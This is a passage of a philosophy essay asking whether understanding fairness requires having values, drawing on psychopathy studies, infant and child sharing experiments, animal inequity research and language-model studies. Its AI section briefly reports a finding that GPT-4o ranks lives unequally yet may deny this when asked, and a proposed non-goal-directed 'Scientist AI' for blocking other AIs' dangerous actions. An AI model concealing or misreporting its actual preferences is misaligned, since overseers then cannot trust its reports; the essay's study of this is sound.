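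The test is also a doubtful guide to moral understanding in general. Levy points out that boxers waive their right not to be punched, and that pinching someone may be less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. Similarly, Ana can waive her claim to more than the 40/40 split gives her, although a stranger can't make the split fair to her by announcing that it is. Someone who said that permission sometimes removes the unfairness would be right, but might do badly on a crude version of the test.

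### Trolleys and frightening people

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say it would be all right to divert it onto a track where it will kill one, but not to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 dilemmas of these two kinds to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups accepted harm at a distance more often than harm up close, with no significant differences between the groups. In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic men. The researchers conclude that people can make such judgments without normal emotional processing.

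With only 14 psychopathic men, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Eleven of the dilemmas involved harming one person up close to benefit others. The psychopathic men accepted the harm more often than the comparison groups did in eight of these, and in four the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points.

The question was also "Would you do it?" rather than "Would it be right?" *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes a study in which 102 students answered both kinds of question. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do the harmful thing for the greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable, as one would expect if they were like Patrick. However, *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses an online study that asked some people what they personally found acceptable and others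 what society would accept. Psychopathic traits seemed to go with differences in both sets of answers, which suggests that knowledge of other people's standards may vary with these traits too.

Agreeing with the majority about moral dilemmas is some evidence that a person understands "wrong", because someone who had no idea what the word meant would be unlikely to find the same dilemmas easy and the same ones hard as everyone else. But even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the person's answers are correct. Ayob and Thornton (2014), in *Psychopathy*, point out that the majority could be wrong about the footbridge. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, thinks that a rational person would push the man. If he is right, someone who agrees with the majority has made a common mistake.

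A more specific weakness appears when the harm is emotional. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired people's judgments about frightening others but hardly affected their judgments about physically hurting them. Levy quotes a psychopathic rapist who said he didn't really understand his victims' fear, because he had been scared himself and hadn't found it unpleasant.

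Sentimentalists could take this as evidence that people judge badly where they feel little. But the rapist's remark also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that he may be wrong about what his victims suffer. He could think fear isn't unpleasant and still grasp perfectly what it means to wrong someone. Feeling fear as others do would have corrected him. Believing what others say about fear might have corrected him too, and a system without values could believe what they say.

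### Refusing two coins

None of these tests involves dividing anything. To study fairness directly, psychologists often use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who wanted only money would accept any amount. But according to *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders*, responders tend to reject offers below about 30 per cent.

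The results for psychopathy conflict. *Unfair offers, unfair offenders?* (Radke, Brazil and colleagues, 2013) cites one study in which students with strong psychopathic traits rejected fewer unfair offers than other students did, and another, by Michael Koenigs and colleagues, in which prisoners with a low-anxiety form of psychopathy rejected more than other prisoners did. Someone who rejects fewer offers may just want the money, and someone who rejects more may be bad at controlling his anger, so neither result is strong evidence about whether he understands fairness.

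Radke and colleagues therefore designed a game that shows what else the proposer could have done. The offer of interest was always eight coins for the proposer and two for the responder, but the alternative varied. Sometimes the proposer could have offered five coins each, which makes the offer of two look mean, and sometimes the only other choice was to keep all ten, which makes it look almost kind.

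The responders were 18 psychopathic offenders, 14 other offenders and 18 men without criminal records. The men without records rejected the two-coin offer 72 per cent of the time when the proposer could have split the coins evenly, but only 29 per cent of the time when he could have kept everything. The psychopathic offenders adjusted in the same direction, though apparently less sharply, with rejection rates of 61 and 44 per cent. The other offenders did not adjust significantly, so a criminal record can't explain the psychopathic men's sensitivity to the alternatives.

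This is some evidence that people with psychopathy can tell a mean offer from an unlucky one. But in the half of rounds where a computer had supposedly picked the split at random, participants still rejected 49 per cent of the two-coin offers, compared with 52 per cent when a person had picked it. Many rejections may have expressed annoyance at getting two coins rather than a judgment that someone had been unfair.

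All the responders were also judging their own treatment. A man who turns down two coins out of resentment has a point of view and minds how others treat him. Like the child with the small slice, he may have learned what unfairness is from his own grievances, then applied the word to other people without caring about them. A system to which nothing matters would have no grievances to learn from, so his understanding of unfairness doesn't show that the system could understand it too.

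*Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, a pilot study of 35 men, also asked for fairness ratings out of 100. Everyone accepted an even split and 32 men rated it 100, while an offer of nothing got an average rating of 16. Two men rated that offer 100. When the experimenter asked why, they said the money belonged to the other player, who could do what he liked with it.

These two men may have fully understood fairness. On Broome's account, an owner who keeps his money is unfair only to people with a claim on it, and the two men thought they had no claim. A researcher who marked their answers as errors would mistake an unusual opinion about claims for a missing concept. Levy cites questionnaire studies with a similar problem, in which psychopathic people had low scores on harm and fairness but normal or nearly normal scores on authority, loyalty and purity. If a questionnaire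 measures how much fairness matters to someone's moral judgments, a low score may reflect indifference rather than ignorance.

### Losing concern after an injury

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, can leave adults with little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. The philosopher Adina Roskies cited such patients to argue against internalism. The patients learned moral language normally before the injury and can still say what is right, but they no longer seem moved to do it. It seems unlikely that they lost their understanding of moral words while keeping the ability to use them.

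Their judgments do change in one respect. Koenigs and colleagues found in 2007 that these patients judged harm at a distance much as other people did, but were more willing to endorse harming someone up close to save others. A respectable minority of philosophers, including Singer, also endorse such harm in the footbridge case, and if they are right, the injury improved the patients' answers. Either way, sharing this view hardly shows that the patients lack the concept of wrongness.

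Jasser's *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* (2017) gives a better reply to Roskies. People with psychopathy or this kind of injury have trouble with prudence as well as morality. A patient may judge that he ought to save money for the rent and then spend it, just as he may judge that he ought to repay his sister and then not do so. He seems to have general difficulty acting on what he thinks he should do. The patients are therefore a problem for the plain form of internalism but not for Smith's, under which they can count as practically irrational, like the depressed woman who fails to phone about the inheritance.

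The patients also learned the word "unfair" while they still cared about things in the usual way. Like the imaginary Patrick, who gradually stops caring about everything, they can show only that a person may still have the concept of unfairness after ceasing to care about it.

### What might be missing

Cima and colleagues think that psychopathic people know right from wrong and don't care. In *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar treats moral judgment as a natural kind, something whose nature we discover by investigation, as chemists did with water. He concludes that psychopathic people have an impaired capacity for moral judgment, neither fully present nor fully absent. On his account, they are not counterexamples to internalism, but he thinks internalism still fails because it cannot explain their deficits.

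Kumar's view fits the mixed results, including the young people who sorted offences correctly without grasping why a teacher's permission makes no difference, but it would also fit almost any result between perfect performance and complete failure. It would be more informative if it predicted which abilities are impaired together.

Levy argues that many psychopathic people lack the full concept of a person. Persons have plans that stretch over years, and harming them is bad partly because it interrupts those plans. Levy thinks people can understand this only if they can project themselves into their own past and future, and there is evidence that some psychopathic people do this poorly. One prisoner said he was going to be an architect, a pilot, a surgeon and a chef, although he wasn't qualified for any of these jobs. Another, who had conned and robbed vulnerable elderly women, said that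 they had got their money's worth from his attentions.

If Levy is right, these men could know that they caused distress, as one can with an animal, but could not intend the harm that only a person can suffer. They would also miss much of what is unfair about cheating someone out of her savings, since savings matter mainly because of what she plans to do with them. Yet a swindler who sells a false pension knows that his victim has plans for her old age, because he uses them to win her trust. Levy acknowledges that his argument may not apply to psychopathic people who successfully pursue long-term plans.

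The deficit Levy describes is also mainly one of imagination. It would explain why somebody cares too little, but it doesn't make caring part of the concept. A thinker without values could understand in detail how people's lives extend over time, and so have what these men lack.

In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong, who took part in the 2012 sorting study, describes experiments in which words such as "murder" flashed up before another task. For most prisoners, these words automatically triggered negative responses in under a second. For prisoners high in psychopathy, the effect was much weaker or absent, although they responded normally to unpleasant things that had nothing to do with morality. He infers that people high in psychopathy can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and that they use moral words in something like Hare's inverted commas.

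The experiments have the advantage of measuring quick responses, which participants can't easily fake. But Sinnott-Armstrong modelled them on research into implicit bias, and the comparison weakens his conclusion. Someone may sincerely believe that people of all races are equal and still have automatic responses that favour her own race. We don't say that she lacks the concept of equality. Likewise, a prisoner who lacks the quick reaction to "murder" may still believe that murder is wrong.

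Ayob and Thornton argue that a person who can never apologise sincerely has seriously impaired moral understanding. A sincere apology requires the capacity for remorse, and knowing when to apologise involves recognising what other people may demand of us. This brings the highest grade of grasp close to Darwall's account of demands. But lack of remorse is one of the traits clinicians use to identify psychopathy, so the inability to apologise sincerely adds no evidence about what these people understand, unless one already accepts that remorse is part of understanding.

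Sackris doubts that psychopaths' moral judgment is impaired. He cites a systematic review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues (2020), which covered 25 years of research and found clinically diagnosed psychopaths "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgments. He also lists a 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld as casting doubt on the impairment. Brain imaging findings conflict. One analysis of 25 studies found no reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, but an earlier analysis that shared 16 of the same publications had found a reduction.

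Sackris's own explanation is that the brain has no separate faculty for moral judgment, so nothing could disable moral judgment and leave other judgment intact. This conclusion is too strong. People have no separate faculty for threading needles, but poor close vision can make someone bad at that and still good at football. Similarly, a weak response to other people's distress could impair judgments about cruelty more than judgments about chess.

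His doubts also raise a problem for the fourth answer. Some critics whom Sackris quotes suspect that people with the diagnosis have little in common except their crimes. If so, many of them may have more concern for others than their reputation suggests, and their good judgment would not be evidence that people can judge well without concern.

Sackris also considers the theory that people make everyday decisions partly by asking themselves how they feel about the options. On that theory, someone whose feelings were generally weak should have trouble choosing a meal or a coat. Sackris takes this to show that weak feelings can't explain a purely moral failing. Psychopathic offenders like some things and dislike others, chase money, and get angry over two coins. If one of them can explain why the 40/40 split is unfair to Ana, he may do it by asking what he would say in her place. To find out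 whether he could explain it without drawing on his own reactions, psychologists would have to test someone who had never wanted or resented anything, and they are unlikely to find such a person.

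## How children and animals respond to unequal shares

A man who cares little about others may still have learned what "unfair" means from the times his brother got more than he did. If everyone learns the concept this way, children first use it to complain about their own shares and later extend it to other people. But a child might instead notice something wrong with how two strangers divide their food before she ever objects to her own share. If infants can first apply something like the concept as onlookers, having a personal stake seems less important to grasping it.

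### Being behind and being ahead

Economists have a simple way of describing people who have a stake in a division and care about more than their own money. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), wanted to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when bargaining with one other person, and why they pay to punish freeloaders. They suggested that some people dislike unequal outcomes. For two people, their formula for how good an outcome is for person i is

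Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is what i gets and xⱼ is what the other person gets. The weight α measures how much i minds being behind, and β how much i minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no greater than α and lies between 0 and 1. With more people, one adds up the gaps between i and everyone else and divides by the number of other people.

Suppose Ana and Ben split 80 into 60 for her and 20 for him, a gap of 40, and both have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25. Ben's utility is 20 − 0.5 × 40 = 0, so he would be just as content if neither of them got anything. Ana's is 60 − 0.25 × 40 = 50. She minds the gap a little, but she still prefers this split to 40/40, which would give her a utility of 40.

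The Gini coefficient of the split is 0.25 whether Ana or Ben calculates it. The Fehr and Schmidt formula gives Ana and Ben different numbers, and it gives a bystander none because she has no share to enter as xᵢ. The formula describes what people want, not what they judge to be fair. For example, Ben's number is 0 whether Ana worked for six hours or slept the whole time. The bystander's lack of a number therefore doesn't show that one needs a share to see what is wrong with the split.

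### Infants who watch other people share

Infants can't say what they think of a division, so psychologists measure how long they look at it, assuming that infants look longer at what they did not expect. Schmidt and Sommerville (2011), in *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, showed 47 infants films of a woman sharing crackers or milk between two other people. A screen hid the amounts until the end, when the infants saw an equal division, such as two crackers each, and an unequal one, such as three and one. They looked at the unequal division for 10.57 seconds on average and at the equal one for 8.07. To check whether infants simply find lopsided pictures more interesting, the researchers also showed the same food without the people, and the infants looked at both arrangements for about seven seconds.

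Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012), in *Do Infants Have a Sense of Fairness?*, used two giraffe puppets that danced and shouted "Yay!" when an experimenter brought two toys or biscuits. Sixteen infants aged 19 months looked for 19.5 seconds when she gave both to one giraffe, compared with 13.4 seconds when she gave one to each. Another sixteen saw motionless, silent giraffes and showed no reliable difference. A third group, who watched her lift covers to reveal that one giraffe already had both toys, showed none either. The split was just as unequal there, so the gap alone can't have surprised the first group, who seem to have been reacting to what the experimenter did.

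A second experiment is closer to desert. An experimenter asked two women to put away some toys and promised them stickers. Either both tidied up, or one did all the work while the other played. The experimenter then gave each woman a sticker. Infants aged 21 months looked for 58.4 seconds on average if only one woman had worked, and for 30.2 seconds if both had. Another group reacted similarly when nobody had promised stickers in advance, so the infants weren't just expecting the experimenter to keep a bargain. But the difference disappeared when the experimenter couldn't see into the toy boxes and so couldn't tell who had worked.

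Only nine infants saw each version of each event, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Still, a rule of "one each" can't explain them, because both women always got one sticker.

Later studies mostly agree about children in their second year but disagree about infants in their first. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, found that 120 nine-month-olds expected an experimenter to give two puppets a biscuit each. But according to *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy*, Ziv and Sommerville found no such expectation at six or nine months, while Meristo and colleagues found one at ten. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* lists a positive result in four-month-olds. It also mentions that 17-month-olds expect people to favour their own group when there isn't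 enough for everyone.

That last finding is a reason to be careful with all of these results. An infant can expect favouritism without approving of it, and one who looks longer at a three-to-one split of crackers may be surprised without thinking that anyone has done wrong. Sloane and colleagues leave open whether infants have an early concern for fairness or have picked up rules about how people usually divide things. Either way, infants can form the expectation without receiving a share of the crackers themselves. But if they have only picked up rules, a system without values might be able to do the same, and what they have done would count as sorting at most.

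Schmidt and Sommerville think the infants in their study were doing more than this. After the films, each infant chose between a Lego brick and a toy doctor, then received the other toy too. A stranger then asked for one of the toys. Of 38 infants, 12 gave away the toy they had chosen, 14 gave away the other toy and 12 gave nothing. Eleven of the 12 who gave away their chosen toy had looked longer at the unequal division. The researchers argue that if the infants had merely learned a convention about crackers, it should have had nothing to do with their generosity.

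Oddly, though, 12 of the 14 who gave away the less-liked toy had looked longer at the *equal* division. Schmidt and Sommerville note that the woman in the film took 15 per cent longer to serve the person who got more, so infants who attended only to her movements might have expected unequal amounts. Such a small difference in timing is weak support for this explanation. Even if the link with generosity is real, it may only mean that some infants pay more attention to people, and so notice both unequal shares and a stranger's request.

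### Children who know the rule and keep the stickers

Slightly older children also divide things more equally when none are for themselves. Sloane and colleagues describe a study in which children aged three and a half helped a doll to hand out four things and divided them equally among four other dolls. In another, children of three and four chose to have two sweets while another child got none, rather than one each.

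The children might have thought that the rule about equal shares didn't apply to them. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) tested this in *I Should but I Won't* with 102 children aged three to eight at a museum in Boston. Each child received four scented stickers. Some could give any number to a child who would visit later, and others only said how many they *should* give.

| Age | Should give | Gave | Other children predicted they would give |
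|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.15 | 1.37 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 2.09 |

At every age, children said they should give about half, but only the oldest came close to doing so. Weakness of will is an unlikely explanation, since the younger children in a second study of 59 children predicted that they would keep more than half. In the first study, the researchers also asked children to say "night" for a picture of the sun and "day" for the moon. Children who were better at holding back the obvious answer did not share more once the researchers took age into account.

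When the youngest children said what they themselves should give, 90 per cent of the reasons that the researchers could classify mentioned fairness, kindness or the like. After they had divided their stickers, only 20 per cent did, and the rest were about what they wanted.

Smith and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds know the norm and give it more weight as they grow up. The Fehr and Schmidt formula can represent this change as a rise in β. A child with a β below 0.5 does best by keeping all four stickers, and a child with a higher β does best by giving two away. A child's β can rise past 0.5 without any change in what she believes about sharing.

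These children are a little like Patrick, who agreed that he ought to help the stranger but stayed at home. Their behaviour suggests that someone can know a rule of fairness, and give a reason for it, well before it has much influence on what she does. But only 11 three- and four-year-olds were in the group that actually shared. Every child in both studies was also either giving stickers or hoping to get some, so none was a pure onlooker. The youngest guessed that another child had given them an average of 2.82 stickers out of four, which may have been wishful thinking.

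### Refusing sweets in seven countries

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept or reject a division of sweets or other treats, and if she rejected it, neither child got anything. Some of the deciding children saw offers of one treat for themselves and four for the other child, while others saw the reverse. All of them also saw equal offers, so the researchers could tell whether they were rejecting the inequality or just the treats.

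In every country studied, children came to reject offers that gave them the smaller share. They did so by the age of four to six in the United States and Canada, and by ten in the Mexican village. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did children also come to reject offers that gave them the larger share, and they did so several years later.

Children therefore seem to act against unfairness to themselves before they act against unfairness to others, as one would expect if fairness grew out of having a stake in the outcome. But a child who gives up one treat so that another child loses four could also be acting out of spite or protecting their own status. Blake and colleagues note that many of the pairs in the Mexican village already knew each other, and that children there may compete less. If the refusals were about status, familiarity and weaker competition would explain why they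 started so late there.

*Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* reports that children of eight and nine refused the larger portion only when another child was present. But some children at every age rejected the small portion even when nobody was there to get the large one. So part of what looks like objecting to unfairness is disappointment at a small portion next to a big one.

Some children refuse four treats because someone else would get one. This is harder to explain as spite or disappointment. The Fehr and Schmidt formula can't explain it either, because accepting leaves the child at 4 − 3β, which is more than 1 if β is below 1, while refusing leaves her at 0. In a related task, Finnish children as young as five preferred throwing something away to keeping more than their share (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023, *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism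 in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*). Blake and colleagues suggest that children may be following a norm they have learned, or protecting their reputation as good partners. A child concerned for her reputation has to know what other people will think unfair.

Comparing these ages doesn't establish that children are onlookers first, because the tasks require different sacrifices. An infant gives up nothing by looking at a giraffe, nor does a three-year-old by saying "I should give two", but a child who refuses a sweet loses it. Some of the delay between expecting equal shares and insisting on them may reflect reluctance to make that sacrifice.

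### Cucumbers and grapes

If fairness starts with minding a small share, other animals may have the beginnings of it too. Brosnan and de Waal's *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003) describes capuchin monkeys that traded tokens with an experimenter for food. According to Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn’t Fair, and It’s Not Just Sour Grapes*, the monkeys completed 95 per cent of the exchanges when a monkey and its neighbour both got cucumber. They completed 60 per cent when the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, and 20 per cent when the neighbour got the grape without doing anything for it. Some monkeys threw the cucumber away. The study covered five pairs, and the researchers did not find the same behaviour in males.

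By refusing the cucumber, these monkeys made the inequality worse. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that in the ultimatum game a refusal takes the money away from both players, whereas in most animal experiments the partner keeps its reward. Suppose a grape is worth 4 to a monkey and a slice of cucumber 1, and its α, the weight it gives to being behind, is 0.5. Eating the cucumber leaves it at 1 − 0.5 × 3, or −0.5, while throwing it away leaves it at 0 − 0.5 × 4, or −2. A monkey whose only objection was to being behind would therefore eat the cucumber. A monkey that refuses could still be protesting at how the experimenter treats it, but that is a different objection from disliking the gap between its reward and its partner's.

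The monkey might also simply want the grape. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, tested this by combining the original data from 23 studies, which covered 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. If animals compare themselves with others, they should refuse more often when a partner gets the better food than when the experimenter only shows it to them or puts it in an empty cage. Across all the species, seeing better food made refusals more likely, but whether a partner got it made no further difference.

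This is strong evidence against a general aversion to inequity across these species, but weaker evidence about any one of them. For capuchins, the comparison rests on three studies and 30 monkeys, and the results are compatible with anything from a slight fall in the odds of refusal to more than a doubling. Ritov and colleagues also had to leave out the studies on dogs, which mostly measure how many times a dog obeys before it gives up. *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs’ responses in inequity paradigms* describes dogs that stop offering a paw when they get nothing and the dog beside them gets a reward.

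Ritov and colleagues also mention the possibility that animals are disappointed in the *person* who could have given them the grape and didn't. Such an animal would have expectations about how a particular partner should treat it, without comparing its share with anyone else's. It would have part of what Darwall and Strawson describe, but no idea of equality. The Fehr and Schmidt formula leaves out that part, because it includes shares and the gaps between them but not how people treat each other.

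### Partners who could change places

In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that fairness began when early humans had to find food jointly or go hungry. Suppose two hunters go after an antelope, one driving it and the other waiting with a spear. Each job has a right way to be done, whoever does it, and the two could swap jobs on another day. Each can therefore see himself as one of two equivalent partners. Neither has any special claim to the meat on account of who he is, so both deserve a share, while someone who did not help with the hunt does not. Because each needs the other, each can protest if the other takes too much, and expect him to listen.

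*Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* describes a related proposal by Tomasello and Jan Engelmann, that an unfair share is bad more because it is disrespectful than because it means less food. This fits the hunters well, since the one with the smaller share may have eaten enough, but his partner has still treated him as a lesser partner.

Some of the evidence from children supports Tomasello. According to Sommerville (2013), three-year-olds usually keep most of what they are given, but tend to share equally with another child after they finish a task together. *The Role of Recipients' Inter-Group Relations and Routine Behaviors* puts equal, spontaneous sharing without joint work at around age five. So joint work seems to bring out fair behaviour early. The animal results also fit his account, if no other species depends on partners as people do. But Ritov and colleagues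 excluded experiments in which animals worked together, which would test his account most directly. They also suggest that some animals may lack the memory to keep track of two sets of rewards, an explanation unrelated to hunting.

The infants are harder for Tomasello to explain. The giraffes had done no work, and the nine-month-olds who expected each giraffe to get a biscuit were too young to have worked with a partner on much of anything. Tomasello could reply that infants inherit this expectation from ancestors who did hunt together, or that infants merely expect equal shares and do not yet think that anyone is owed one. Both replies are reasonable. But if the expectation is inherited, the joint work took place in the history of the species, and a modern infant could apply the expectation to strangers before ever having a partner of its own. The second reply is consistent with the idea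 that a child needs partners to understand "owe", but leaves open whether she needs them to tell equal divisions from unequal ones, or earned rewards from unearned ones.

Even if the evidence had shown that every child objects first to her own small share, then to her friends' and only then to a stranger's, it would not follow that a thinker needs a personal stake to grasp fairness. People may well have developed geometry to measure their fields, but a student who owns no land can learn it. Similarly, the order in which children come to understand fairness doesn't show what is required to understand it.

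Someone who thinks a stake is necessary could object that people never stop relying on theirs. A girl who judges a division between two strangers may do it by imagining herself with the smaller share, so that she draws on her own dislike of being behind every time, not just when she first learned the word. This is a more serious argument than the appeal to origins, and most people may judge this way. But imagining oneself with the smaller share is a method of reaching the verdict. Many children and some adults work out seven plus five on their fingers, but fingers are not part of what "twelve" means. To show that a stake is part of what "unfair" means, one would need a reason to think that no other method could lead to the same verdicts and the same explanations of them.

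## What language models show

A girl who judges a division between two strangers may imagine herself with the smaller share. A language model has never had a share of anything, so it must produce its verdicts in some other way. It is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. For example, given an account of the fishing village followed by "When the owner took his share in the week of the wedding, the villagers called it", a model computes one probability for "fair" and another for "unfair".

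McDowell thought that nobody wholly outside an outlook could anticipate how its concepts apply to new cases. If a model without values gets the wedding right, and does as well on thousands of other new cases, he seems to be wrong about sorting cases. But perhaps the models do have values, or succeed less often than they seem to. They also learn from text written by people who care about fairness.

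### Do language models have values?

The answer may depend on how developers trained the model. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that in pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast collection of books, articles and websites. The result is a "base model". Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like.

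A base model is the best available candidate for a system without values. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. In their view, a model trained only to match the patterns of human text is not.

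Accuracy is the standard developers use when they adjust a base model. Someone might reply that predicting accurately is also the model's own goal, but the model does nothing to make the world easier to predict.

A base model can still write as if it had goals. If the text so far is a letter in which Ana demands 60 of the 80, the model will probably continue the demand. Ana's concerns guide the output until the letter ends, as the villagers' concerns guide the ethnographer, but the model has no concerns of its own to go back to afterwards. Bengio and colleagues point out that other software can exploit this kind of writing by putting a goal into the text and carrying out the actions the model writes.

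It is less clear whether chat assistants have values of their own. People compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Bengio and colleagues think this typically makes a model goal-directed. The goals come largely from the developer. *Governing AI through character* (2026) notes that Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, often brings its own judgments into training through its choice of principles, prompts and labels. The developer's influence doesn't settle whether the resulting priorities are the assistant's own, since children also get many of their values from other people.

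Developers also train agents, which learn by trial and error to reach goals such as repairing a faulty program. If pursuing a goal in a lasting, organised way is enough to have values, agents are the models most likely to have them, but if valuing requires feeling, an agent may be no closer to having values than a base model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people determine its objectives. The term is useful because it leaves open whether anything matters to the system.

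### Measuring what a model prefers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that value systems have already emerged in language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference.

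They then tried to explain the answers by giving each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistency. The predicted probability that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, its rival has 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

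The formula fitted the answers of larger models better, and those answers contained fewer cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. Random preferences would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

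These answers are too orderly to be noise, but order isn't enough for having values. A shop's price list ranks everything in it without cycles, yet it has no values. Values also guide what their holder does. The museum question comes closer to testing this, but the model only has to name a painting, which is very different from rescuing one.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that it does not weigh lives equally and would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that the model may deny that preference if asked directly.

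In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice had produced this ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose that option every time. When they removed the option, the model again favoured some countries over others.

Someone forced to choose between shades of beige may choose consistently without caring which she gets. The forced choices are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o values some people's lives less. But the neutral answers are also weak evidence that it values people's lives equally, because an assistant trained to avoid offence might give such answers whatever its other tendencies were. Khan and colleagues tested only one model on this point, measured its preferences differently from how Mazeika and colleagues did, and did not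 test whether the rankings of parrots and paintings would hold if there were a neutral option.

Ye and colleagues warn that a word like "values" may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. They use such words only for measurable patterns in a model's output and do not claim that any psychological state lies behind them. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on Mazeika's method, also leaves open whether AI systems have values.

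This uncertainty weakens the case against McDowell, because most research tests assistants rather than base models. If an assistant sorts fair and unfair divisions well, his defenders can say that its later training gave it values. A critic would need to show that a base model sorts them equally well, or that the assistant's later training did not give it values.

### A predictor without goals

The defenders' reply would not apply to the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories about the causes of what it observes, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. They argue that the system could model people who have goals without having goals itself. If so, it could presumably also model people who care about fairness.

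Suppose the villagers are still arguing about the film company's money, and someone asks the Scientist AI how likely they are to settle on half a share for the owner. It would combine the predictions of different theories about what the custom is for, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit past verdicts. This procedure doesn't seem to require the system to care how the argument ends.

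It is harder to see how the system would judge whether a full share would *be* unfair. Bengio and colleagues want it to estimate whether a statement is true, not how likely people are to write it. The villagers' vote is an event the system could later observe, but unfairness is not, so the system would need a theory of what makes a share unfair, with people's verdicts as its main evidence. It could perhaps discount verdicts that rested on false rumours or on the owner's bribes. But it would also have to decide which other verdicts to discount, and people disagree about that for moral reasons.

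Bengio and colleagues say that it seems impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case. This is close to what philosophers mean when they call moral concepts shapeless. The researchers nevertheless expect a learning system to estimate the probability of harm well enough to block dangerous actions by other AI systems, with people choosing how much risk to accept. Such a system would predict harm but leave it to people to care about it, so it might understand moral concepts without having values of its own. But this is a research plan, so it provides no evidence yet that understanding can exist without values.

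### Sorting fair from unfair

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published an early test of sorting, the ETHICS dataset, in 2021. Its justice part covers impartiality and desert. An item in this style might read, "I stopped driving Ben to work because he moved to another town," or, "because he bought a green coat," and the model has to say whether the reason is acceptable. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reports that the dataset's designers took the correct answers from crowd-sourced judgments and filtered the items to reduce telltale wording. Without the filtering, a model could do well just by noticing that coats appear in bad reasons, without any grasp of impartiality.

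The dataset is now mainly of historical interest. Its items have been on the internet for years, and Snoswell and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on public tests like this one. A model might then score well only because it has seen the answers.

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one collected verdicts from the models, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 33 had the models justify their verdicts. So most of this research concerns the lowest grade of grasp.

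The tests also tend to make it easier than it is in life to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper in which the model had to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. The others gave the model those details. Someone who writes "The owner stayed ashore for his daughter's wedding" has already left out the weather, the price of cod and the colour of his boots. McDowell's doubt was largely about whether an outsider could tell which facts matter, and a question written this way has much of that selection already made. A better test would give the model a month of village gossip that mentions the wedding once.

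*Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that researchers often confuse. One is to predict how a given population would judge a case. The other is to reach the verdict a moral theory implies and show how it follows from the theory and the relevant facts. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other.

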